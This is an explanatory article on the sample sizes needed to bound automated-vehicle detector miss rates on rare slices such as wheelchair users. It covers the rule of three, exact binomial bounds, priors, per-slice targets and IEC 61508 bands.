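# Sample sizes needed to bound failure rates on rare data slices

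## What it means to bound a miss rate on a rare slice

An automated vehicle's perception system consists of sensors, such as cameras, and a detector, the software that finds road users in the sensor data. Before release, engineers run the detector on scenes in which human annotators have marked every road user, and they count how many it misses. Suppose the scenes contain 300 wheelchair users and the detector finds all of them. What can the engineers conclude about how often it will miss a wheelchair user on the road?

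A test without a miss does not show that a detector never misses. Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery spread and some reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication absent from one series can still occur in the next. A series without failures does support an upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, the shortcut that Eypasch and colleagues recommended, 300 trials without a failure put that bound at about 1%, with 95% confidence and under certain conditions. A detector that misses one in every 200 wheelchair users still has a better than one-in-five chance of completing 300 trials without a miss.

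### Slices, encounters and misses

The wheelchair users in this test form a slice, a defined subset of the situations the system encounters. A slice can be one class of object, or one class under one condition, such as pedestrians at night. When Hüger (2026) sorted test images into slices in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, only two of 1,000 images from a public driving dataset fell under night or low light, and three under glare. He gave no separate detection results for either slice.

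A miss is a failure to detect an object that the system was required to detect. The safety requirement therefore has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as how near a person must be before the system has to detect them, and whether "pedestrian" counts as a correct detection of a person in a wheelchair.

Bounding a miss rate also requires defining what counts as one trial. A camera takes many images a second, so a wheelchair user crossing the road appears in a long run of them, and missing the person in one image usually does no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through an example with a car stopped in the vehicle's path. The tracker, software that carries detected objects over from one image to the next, loses the stopped car after nine consecutive images without a detection. After five more, the vehicle crashes into it.

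The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. Hüger ran the nano version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 200 images picked at random and on 200 picked for their risk. Counted by labelled pedestrian, the detector did worse on the random images, where it missed 95.5% against 87.3%. Counted by image, it did far worse on the risky ones: 98.5% of them showed a missed pedestrian under a risky condition, against 34.0% of the random images. (Part of that gap is built in, because an image with no risky condition could not count.)

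For a safety claim, the sensible default unit is the encounter, which is one meeting between the system and one object, from the first moment the object is relevant to the vehicle to the last. The miss rate of a slice is then the probability that an encounter in that slice ends in a miss, and the target rate is the highest miss rate that the safety requirement tolerates there. Both rates refer to the road rather than the test set, so they depend on the operational distribution, which is the situations the system will meet in use and how often each occurs.

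### How an average hides a slice

Take a detector that meets 10,000 road users, of whom 20 are in wheelchairs.

| Road users | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,980 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The detector finds 99.5% of all road users but only half of the 20 in wheelchairs. Its overall miss rate of 0.5% hardly depends on how well it detects wheelchair users. That rate would rise to 0.6% if the detector missed all 20 and drop to 0.4% if it found them all.

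Even an average that gives every class the same weight can obscure poor performance on one of them. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. They scored each detector by average precision, a measure out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports wrong ones. The best detector, YOLOX, scored 49.5 across nine equally weighted categories but only 8.8 on cane users.

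The same detector scored 72.2 on people propelling their own wheelchairs and 44.1 on pedestrians without any aid, so a class that is rare on the road is not necessarily hard to detect. Neither score converts into a miss rate. The detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without aids, which matters little if the vehicle only needs to know that a person is there. The wheelchair users were graduate students taking turns in three wheelchairs, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the people a vehicle will meet.

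### The estimate and the bound

In the opening case, the engineers can estimate the miss rate by dividing misses by encounters, which gives zero. Three encounters without a miss would give the same estimate, because it doesn't reflect the length of the test. An upper confidence bound takes that length into account. The engineers compute it from the test results using a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. At that level, the bound is too high to be useful after three encounters without a miss, but falls to about 1% after 300.

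Anyone claiming that a detector meets its target miss rate has to compare the target with the bound, not with a single best estimate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which uses an airliner's terrain warning system as its example, explains that a best estimate of a program's failure rate does not show whether the true rate is above or below the required threshold. Errors in the estimate can also carry over into calculations that use it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises earlier work for putting estimated detection probabilities straight into a model of the whole system. If an estimate is too favourable, the verdict on the system may be too, so the paper replaces each estimate with an interval.

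A bound above the target does not show that the detector is unsafe. The test may simply have been too short to tell.

The 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If the engineers repeated the whole test many times, each time with fresh encounters from the same distribution, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or above the true miss rate. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, insisted that this frequency applies to a long series of intervals and not to any single one, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) recall in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Once the engineers have computed their 1% bound, their detector's true miss rate is either below it or above it, and the 95% is not the probability that it is below.

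Suppose a company has a hundred detectors, each with a true miss rate slightly above 1%, and tests each on 300 wheelchair users. About five will get through without a miss by luck, and the company will state a false bound of 1% for each of them. The method has worked as designed, because the bound is above the true rate for the other 95. But the company would put the five that passed on the road, so every detector it deploys would have a false bound. A company whose detectors are mostly excellent would run the same test, state the same bound and almost always be right.

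So the probability that this one detector meets its target depends on how good such detectors tend to be, which the test does not measure. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible the various miss rates were before the test, and Greenland and colleagues treat the result as a different kind of interval with further assumptions behind it. Even specialists sometimes mistake a confidence level for this probability. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question, which is the reading that Greenland and colleagues reject. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants,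 from students to professional statisticians, and found misunderstandings of this sort in every group.

### When test cases behave like coin tosses

The calculation behind such a bound treats each encounter as a toss of the same biased coin, with tails as a miss. For software that always gives the same output for the same input, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, attribute the randomness to the inputs. The program always fails on the same inputs, but which input comes next is a matter of chance. Its failure probability is the share of inputs on which it fails, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

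Ladkin lists the conditions under which this model holds and says they must be met rigorously. Engineers disagree about whether real software can meet them. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that modelling software this way is flawed. Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples broke the conditions. His reply supports the mathematics, but engineers must still show that their own case meets the conditions. For a detector, four of them matter most.

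Trials must be independent, meaning that a miss in one encounter must not change the odds of a miss in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make this assumption for successive decisions of a vehicle's software and concede that it is "only approximate, at best". Counting images as trials badly violates the assumption, because neighbouring images of one person are nearly identical. Memory inside the software can also violate it. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with this by treating everything the program receives between one reset and the next as a single input. For a detector with a tracker, an encounter can serve as that single input, as long as nothing carries over from one encounter to the next.

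**The probability of a miss must stay constant** throughout the test and afterwards, and a software update can change it. If the engineers draw encounters at random from a stable mix, each draw has the same overall chance of a miss, even if some wheelchair users are harder to detect than others. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle* that wheelchairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that the occupant may hide part of the chair. Even among ordinary pedestrians, the detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) more often missed people seen from the side and people standing with their legs aligned, as they do when waiting at a crossing.

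The bound then holds for the mix as a whole, and a group within it can go unnoticed, as the wheelchair users did among the 10,000. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes dividing the situations further until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each class. He admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources. Each division also leaves fewer test cases per class.

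A measured miss rate applies only to the distribution the test examples came from. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but in Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Similarly, if all 300 wheelchair users in a test sat in manual chairs in daylight, the 1% bound applies only to manual chairs in daylight.

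Ladkin asks for identical distributions because even a small difference can cause failures. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by one particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its normal function. Past records will usually not include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the two distributions agree everywhere else. The software's surroundings matter too, including conditions that nobody thought to record. In another of Ladkin's cases, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS in any way, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

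**The bound assumes that every failure is detected.** A detector's output doesn't include the people it missed, so engineers need a separate record of who was there, and wrong labels in that record can hide misses. Ladkin warns that one failure can also mask another. Sometimes the right answer cannot be observed. When a safety monitor makes the vehicle brake, for example, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct it by simulation, with results that depend on the simulation model. If the annotators overlooked one wheelchair user whom the detector also missed, the true result is one miss in 301 encounters rather than zero in 300, and the upper bound rises by more than half.

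## The rule of three and exact binomial bounds

A short calculation gives the 1% bound for 300 wheelchair users. Solving it for the sample size instead gives the number of encounters needed to meet a stricter target.

### From a clean test to a bound

Let p be the detector's true miss rate on the slice, so that it finds each wheelchair user with probability 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the detector gets through n encounters without a miss (a clean test) with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 encounters, that probability is 22% at a miss rate of 0.5%, 4.9% at 1% and 0.2% at 2%.

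A clean test is therefore strong evidence against a miss rate of 2% and weak evidence against 0.5%. To get a 95% upper bound, the engineers look for the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The nth root of both sides gives 1 − p, and hence the bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this 95% confidence bound is 0.99%. If the detector's true miss rate were higher than that, the chance of a test with no misses would be below 5%.

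The rule of three replaces the root with a division. Taking natural logarithms turns the first equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Both approximations increase the result, so the rule never gives a bound that is too low.

The rule's error is negligible in long tests but grows as tests get shorter. After 300 clean trials the rule gives 1.00% instead of 0.99%. After 20 it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and after ten, 30% instead of 25.9%. After two it gives 150%, which is impossible for a probability. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to more than 30 trials. In a letter printed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), Richard Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact value for three or more trials.

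Browne misstated the exact formula, using 0.95 in place of 0.05, as Robert Winkler of Duke University pointed out in his reply. For 300 trials without a failure, the misstated formula gives a bound of 0.017%, nearly 60 times too low.

### The rule in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to physicians in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) quote in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, included a surgeon's perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality.

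Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. By the rule of three, a bound of 12% corresponds to only about 25 patients. Some surgeons had already declared keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to do so on the strength of single studies.

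Drug surveillance, reliability engineering and safety certification use the same reasoning, according to Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. They give the general rule as −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of a false bound. The numerator is 3.0 when α is 5% and 4.6 when α is 1%.

### How many clean trials a target requires

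To plan a test, engineers set p to the target rate and solve the equation for n, which gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

| Target miss rate | Clean encounters for 95% confidence | Clean encounters for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the target failure rate tenfold requires about ten times as many encounters, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. Even extreme confidence levels increase the number only moderately. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that set uncertain cases aside, allows each bound a 5% / 315 chance of being wrong, because it selects among many acceptance rules using the same images. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then takes 171 examples with no errors, instead of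 the 59 needed at 95% confidence.

The figures are the same for any system, provided the trials are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also arrives at 2,995 for critical fields, such as amounts, that software reads from financial documents, but notes that this is not a universal recommendation.

Whether a sample is large enough depends on the target failure rate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which is about passing cases from a complex model to a simpler one, concludes that even modest samples provide meaningful guarantees. Its target is a failure rate of at most 20% at 90% confidence, which takes 11 cases with no failures. A target of 0.1% at the same confidence would take 2,302.

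### When the test contains misses

Clopper and Pearson published the general solution in 1934. If the detector misses k of n people, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the probability of k or fewer misses is exactly 5%.

The probability of exactly j misses is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n encounters end in a miss. The bound is the value of p at which these terms, summed from j = 0 to j = k, equal 0.05. When k = 0, the sum is (1 − p)^n, so the exact bound for a clean test is a special case. Other values of k usually have no neat formula, but a spreadsheet can compute the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

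When misses are rare, the bound is again close to a fixed numerator divided by n:

| Misses | Numerator | Bound after 300 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 5.6% |

If the detector misses three of the 300 wheelchair users, the best estimate of its miss rate is 1%, but the bound is about 2.6%. At a true rate of 2.6%, the engineers would expect seven or eight misses and would see three or fewer about one time in twenty. They would need 773 encounters with no more than three misses to bring the bound down to 1%.

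The bound gets proportionally closer to the estimate as misses accumulate. It is nearly five times the estimate after one miss, 1.7 times after ten and 1.2 times after a hundred. A few hundred encounters are therefore enough to measure a poor detector's miss rate fairly well, but not a good one's.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for losing its simplicity as soon as a failure occurs, which tempts people to mix methods when they compare options. Suppose detector A misses none of 300 people and detector B misses one of 300. Applying the rule of three to A gives an upper bound of 1%, while dividing misses by encounters for B gives 0.33%, so B looks three times better despite its miss. The exact bounds, 1.0% for A and 1.6% for B, rank them correctly.

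### Other methods at zero misses

Textbooks and statistical software include several other ways to compute a bound. These methods give nearly the same bound for 150 misses in 300 encounters, but widely different bounds when a test has no misses.

| Method | Approximate bound | After 300 clean encounters | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is just above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 0% | almost 100% |
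| Jeffreys, one-sided | 1.9/n | 0.64% | 15% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 2.7/n | 0.89% | 7% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 3.0/n | 0.99% | 5% |
| Clopper-Pearson, upper end of a two-sided interval | 3.7/n | 1.22% | 2.5% |

The last column shows how often each method can give a false bound. For example, a detector with a miss rate of 0.65%, just above the Jeffreys bound, would still complete the test without a miss about one time in seven, and each time the engineers would state a bound that is too low. At a nominal confidence of 95%, this should happen at most one time in twenty.

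**The Wald interval**, which most introductory courses teach, is the estimated miss rate, p̂, plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It assumes that the number of misses follows a bell curve whose width can be estimated from the data. With no misses, the estimated width is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0%.

The Wald interval can also perform badly when some trials fail. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a nominal 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of the total. In those tests, the upper end of the interval falls from just above 0.5% to just below it when the number of trials rises from 591 to 592.

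**Wilson's interval** (1927) keeps the bell curve but calculates its width separately for each candidate miss rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no misses. Its one-sided 95% bound after a clean test is 2.7/(n + 2.7). Its weakness is that a bell curve is symmetrical, whereas counts of rare events pile up near zero and have a long tail to the right. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) identifies this skewness as the reason good one-sided bounds can be even harder to construct than two-sided intervals.

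**The Jeffreys interval** is Bayesian and combines the test result with a prior distribution that statisticians use to represent little or no knowledge. This prior gives miss rates below 1% a probability of about 6%, gives rates above 99% the same, and puts half of its probability above 50%. A test with no misses makes the high rates very unlikely, and the prior's concentration near zero then lowers the bound to 1.9/n. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples, but they found its upper limit too low at zero failures and replaced it in that case with the upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

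Many programs print that two-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it, so only the 2.5% at the upper end remains. The interval then gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. An engineer who copies its upper end reports 1.22%, which is correct at 97.5% confidence, while the one-sided 95% limit is 0.99%.

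Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence requires. They prefer intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, even if they do so less often at some true rates. Corcoran and Mehta disagree in a comment published with the article, saying they would rather exceed the stated confidence than fall below it. In another comment, George Casella also disagrees, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Guaranteeing the stated confidence requires wider intervals or longer tests, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for these increases.

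When engineers must guarantee 95% confidence from the test alone, the exact binomial formula gives the lowest possible one-sided upper bound after a test with no misses. Suppose another method gave a bound of 0.8% after 300 clean encounters. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.9% would pass such a test 6.6% of the time, and the method's bound would be wrong each time, which is more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The same argument rules out any fixed bound below 0.99%, the exact formula's result.

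Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers outcomes between complete success and complete failure, gives a valid but much looser bound: 7.1% after 300 trials without a failure, compared with about 1% from the exact binomial method, both at 95% confidence. By the formulas in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), a 1% bound at the same confidence requires 14,979 failure-free trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 299 with the exact method.

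### The dispute over prior knowledge

Engineers usually know something about a detector before they test it, but the exact bound ignores that knowledge. Winkler and colleagues think this is a mistake, especially when a test finds no failures. Their main example is a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans easier to read. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known rate.

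Priors that represent ignorance don't help, because there are several and they give different bounds. Winkler and colleagues examine a family of them that includes the Jeffreys prior and the uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95th percentile of the updated distribution is 1.8% with the uniform prior, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero with other priors in the family. Every prior in the family also gives a probability of one half to reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

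Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend an informative prior, which expresses what people know. They choose one with a mean equal to the old agent's risk and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Updating it with the data from the 167 patients lowers the 95th percentile to 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

Winkler and colleagues' result depends heavily on the shape of the curve they fitted to their two assumptions. With the old agent, 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time, so the trial is weak evidence that the new agent is any safer. Yet the expected risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, because the curve gives a probability of about two-thirds to risks below one in a million. Neither assumption is about risks that low.

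The same three researchers describe a real case in *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000). Smith's newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test had come back negative for all of the roughly 13,000 babies before her. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If its false-positive rate was at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, the probability that she had it was only 1.7%. With an informative prior, the researchers estimated 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

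They also tried other priors. Depending on the prior, the expected false-positive rate after the same 13,000 results was one in 2,300, one in 14,000 or one in 30,000. With 100 false positives in 1.3 million tests, the choice of prior would hardly have mattered. Winkler concludes that people with little data are obliged to think hard about the prior. An independent assessor could instead conclude from the same figures that the developer's opinion decides the result when data are scarce.

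Casey's case also shows that a cautious value for one quantity can lead to an incautious value for another. The high false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely, which could have led doctors to dismiss a sick child's result. When engineers only compare a miss rate with a target, a higher value is always more cautious. But if a company compares the upper bound for a new detector with the long record of an old one, it may keep the worse detector on the road because the new one has had less testing.

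The other main criticism in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* is that combining several bounds makes the result even more conservative. Suppose a vehicle can lose sight of a wheelchair user through a fault in the detector or in the tracker, and separate tests of 300 trials each show no failures. Each test gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%, so adding the bounds gives about 2%. But if the two failure rates added up to 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in either test. The correct 95% bound on their sum is therefore about 1%.

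Wesley Eddings, the other letter writer in the exchange with Winkler, would let readers choose their own prior and report only how well each possible failure rate explains the data. By this measure, the exact 95% bound is the rate at which a test with no failures is one-twentieth as probable as it would be for a system that never fails. Winkler agrees that this is worth reporting but replies that people usually have to make a decision, which requires a probability that takes the prior into account.

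The exact bound is useful for a detector because a company and an assessor can agree on it without agreeing on anything else about the system. An informative prior could justify a lower figure, but only if the assessor accepts the evidence behind it, such as how earlier versions performed on the road.

### The chance that a good detector passes

With the sample sizes above, bad detectors rarely pass, but many good ones fail too. At a target of 0.1%, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly on target has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. A detector with a miss rate of 0.05% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the target, passes 74% of the time.

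A detector has a 90% chance of passing if its miss rate p satisfies (1 − p)^2,995 = 0.9, which gives p = 0.0035%. This is about 28 times lower than the target. The ratio is nearly the same for every low target because it is approximately ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 2.996/0.105, where 5% is the chance that a detector exactly on target passes and 90% is the chance that the better detector does.

Engineers can improve these odds by designing a longer test that allows a few failures. The Clopper-Pearson calculation gives the number of samples needed to keep the upper bound on the failure rate within the 0.1% target at 95% confidence.

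| Misses allowed | Encounters required | Chance of passing, twice as good as target | Chance of passing, five times as good | Chance of passing, ten times as good | Margin for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% | 28 times |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% | 4.4 times |
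| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 98% | over 99% | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 16,959 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% | 2.4 times |

The first allowed miss helps most, and further ones help less. Allowing one miss makes the test 58% longer, but the detector then needs to be only about nine times as good as its target, rather than 28 times. Even in a test of almost 17,000 encounters that allows ten misses, a detector only twice as good as its target has a 77% chance of passing.

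A detector whose true miss rate equals the target passes any test in the table at most 5% of the time. Allowing misses doesn't lower the standard as long as the engineers fix both the number of encounters and the number of allowed misses in advance. If they plan a test that allows no misses, see a miss and then switch to a longer test, a bad detector gets a second chance to pass and the 5% limit no longer holds.

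If no more encounters are available, the engineers have to weaken the claim. With one miss in 2,995 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.16%. They can still claim a bound of 0.1%, but only at about 80% confidence, because a detector with a 0.1% miss rate would have one miss or none in about 20% of such tests.

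## From a safety target to a tolerable miss rate per slice

Each sample size above is calculated from a target miss rate. Safety targets, however, usually limit accidents per hour or per kilometre of driving, so engineers have to work out how many misses such a limit allows.

### The conversion

Suppose a vehicle meets the road users in a slice λ times per hour of driving and misses each one with probability p, and that a miss leads to an accident with probability h. On average, misses then cause λ × p × h accidents per hour. If the safety target allows at most A accidents per hour from this slice, the highest tolerable miss rate is

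p = A / (λ × h)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 10⁻⁸, or one accident in 100 million hours. Suppose also that the vehicle meets a person pushing a pram once every 100 hours, and that one miss in ten causes an accident. The target miss rate for people with prams is then 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 100,000 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299,572 encounters without a miss.

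The probability h has to describe the encounters that the detector misses, and these may be more dangerous than average. Suppose half of all encounters happen at night. By day, the detector misses one person in a million, and one miss in 20 causes an accident. At night, it misses 19 in a million, and three misses in 20 cause an accident. Multiplying the average miss rate, ten in a million, by the average harm probability, one in ten, gives one accident per million encounters. The true figure is 1.45, because most misses happen at night, when a miss is more likely to cause an accident. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW justified releasing a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Where two factors depend on a common cause, the paper recommends cautious estimates or a finer division of the situations.

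A is also only a share of the accidents the whole system is allowed to cause. Werling and colleagues reserve a provisional share for each hazardous situation and move shares between situations once they know how well the system handles each.

### Why a rarer slice takes just as much driving

Now suppose the vehicle meets a wheelchair user only once every 10,000 hours, and everything else stays the same.

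| | People with prams | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving per encounter | 100 | 10,000 |
| Target miss rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| Clean encounters for 95% confidence | 299,572 | 2,995 |
| Hours of driving to collect them | 30 million | 30 million |

The target for wheelchair users is a hundred times more lenient, so the engineers need only a hundredth as many encounters. But each encounter takes a hundred times as long to find, and the two effects cancel exactly. By the rule of three, the test needs 3/p encounters, and each takes 1/λ hours to find. Replacing p with A/(λh) gives

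hours = 3 / (p × λ) = 3h / A

in which λ no longer appears. With these numbers, the result is 30 million hours whatever the slice. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years.

Counting accidents instead of misses would take 3/A, or 300 million hours. Misses are ten times as frequent as the accidents they cause, so counting them makes the test ten times shorter. This reduction depends on knowing h, and it would disappear if every miss caused an accident.

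The cancellation applies only to encounters that the engineers collect by ordinary driving. If they can stage encounters on a test track, the hours between natural encounters no longer matter, and they need 2,995 trials for wheelchair users and 299,572 for people with prams. A limit on total accidents therefore makes the rarest slices the easiest to test, as long as the staged encounters resemble those on the road.

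### Total accidents or the risk to each person

The drawback of the lenient target for wheelchair users is that it allows the detector to miss them at a hundred times the rate allowed for people with prams, only because there are fewer wheelchair users.

Suppose everyone in both groups meets 1,000 such vehicles a year. A person with a pram has an accident in one encounter in a million, so can expect one every thousand years. A wheelchair user has an accident in one encounter in 10,000, so can expect one every ten years. Both slices meet the limit of 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour of driving.

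For an even smaller group, the formula would require no detection at all. The target miss rate reaches 100% when λ × h equals A, which here means one encounter in ten million hours. Werling and colleagues apply this reasoning to a tree that falls onto the motorway just in front of the car. They estimate that this happens about six times in a billion hours and severely injures someone one time in ten. They set no requirement because they accept the risk even if the car never reacts. This is sensible for trees, but the same arithmetic would permit a vehicle that never stops for a sufficiently rare kind of person.

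The alternative is to cap the risk to each person. If R is the highest tolerable number of accidents per person per year, and each person has E encounters a year, the target becomes

p = R / (E × h)

This formula does not depend on the size of the group. With R at one in 1,000 (far too lenient for a real system, but convenient here), E at 1,000 and h at one in ten, the target is 10⁻⁵ for both groups. The wheelchair slice now needs 299,572 clean encounters instead of 2,995. Collecting them by ordinary driving would take three billion hours instead of 30 million.

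A limit on total accidents lets a company spend its effort where it prevents the most injuries. Reducing the miss rate for wheelchair users from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ prevents about one accident per 100 million hours. Reducing the rate for people with prams from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ prevents almost as many and may be much cheaper. But a small group then bears a hundred times the risk of everyone else, and its members cannot opt out of meeting the vehicles. A regulator could cap both total accidents and individual risk, and apply whichever cap is stricter on each slice. For small groups, that would be the individual cap. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, suggest that targets for individual components could make fairness requirements easier to meet, but they do not work out an example.

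A limit on total accidents also depends on how engineers draw the slices. If they split wheelchair users into manual and powered chair users and allow each group 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, the limit for wheelchair users as a whole doubles. To prevent this, they have to divide the original allowance between the two groups. An individual cap stays the same however they divide the slice.

### The failure bands of IEC 61508

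In many industries, engineers take their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a band of tolerable failure rates. The bands are in failures per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and in failures per hour for functions that work continuously.

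Annex D of the standard's Part 7 offers guidelines for judging existing software by its operating record. It uses the mathematics behind the rule of three, with hours taking the place of trials for continuous functions. Ladkin tabulates the records without failures that this approach requires:

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% confidence | Failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% confidence |
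|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

Each record is just long enough to bring the upper bound down to the lenient end of the band. Ladkin's table for demands misprints the label of the last two rows as "SIL 1". These rows belong to SIL 3 and SIL 4 according to the bands, which Werling and colleagues also reproduce.

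Both slices in the example work out to one miss per ten million hours, which is at the lenient end of SIL 3. One slice has one encounter per 100 hours and a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, and the other has one encounter per 10,000 hours and a miss rate of 10⁻³. The table's requirement for this hourly rate is 30 million clean hours.

Ladkin examined Annex D after an industry query in 2010 and concluded that it is not a helpful guide. He writes that it contains less than a basic statistics course and too little for non-experts to apply the methods successfully. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to enter the hours they have logged and read off a level, but this generally fails because their software does not meet the conditions for the calculation.

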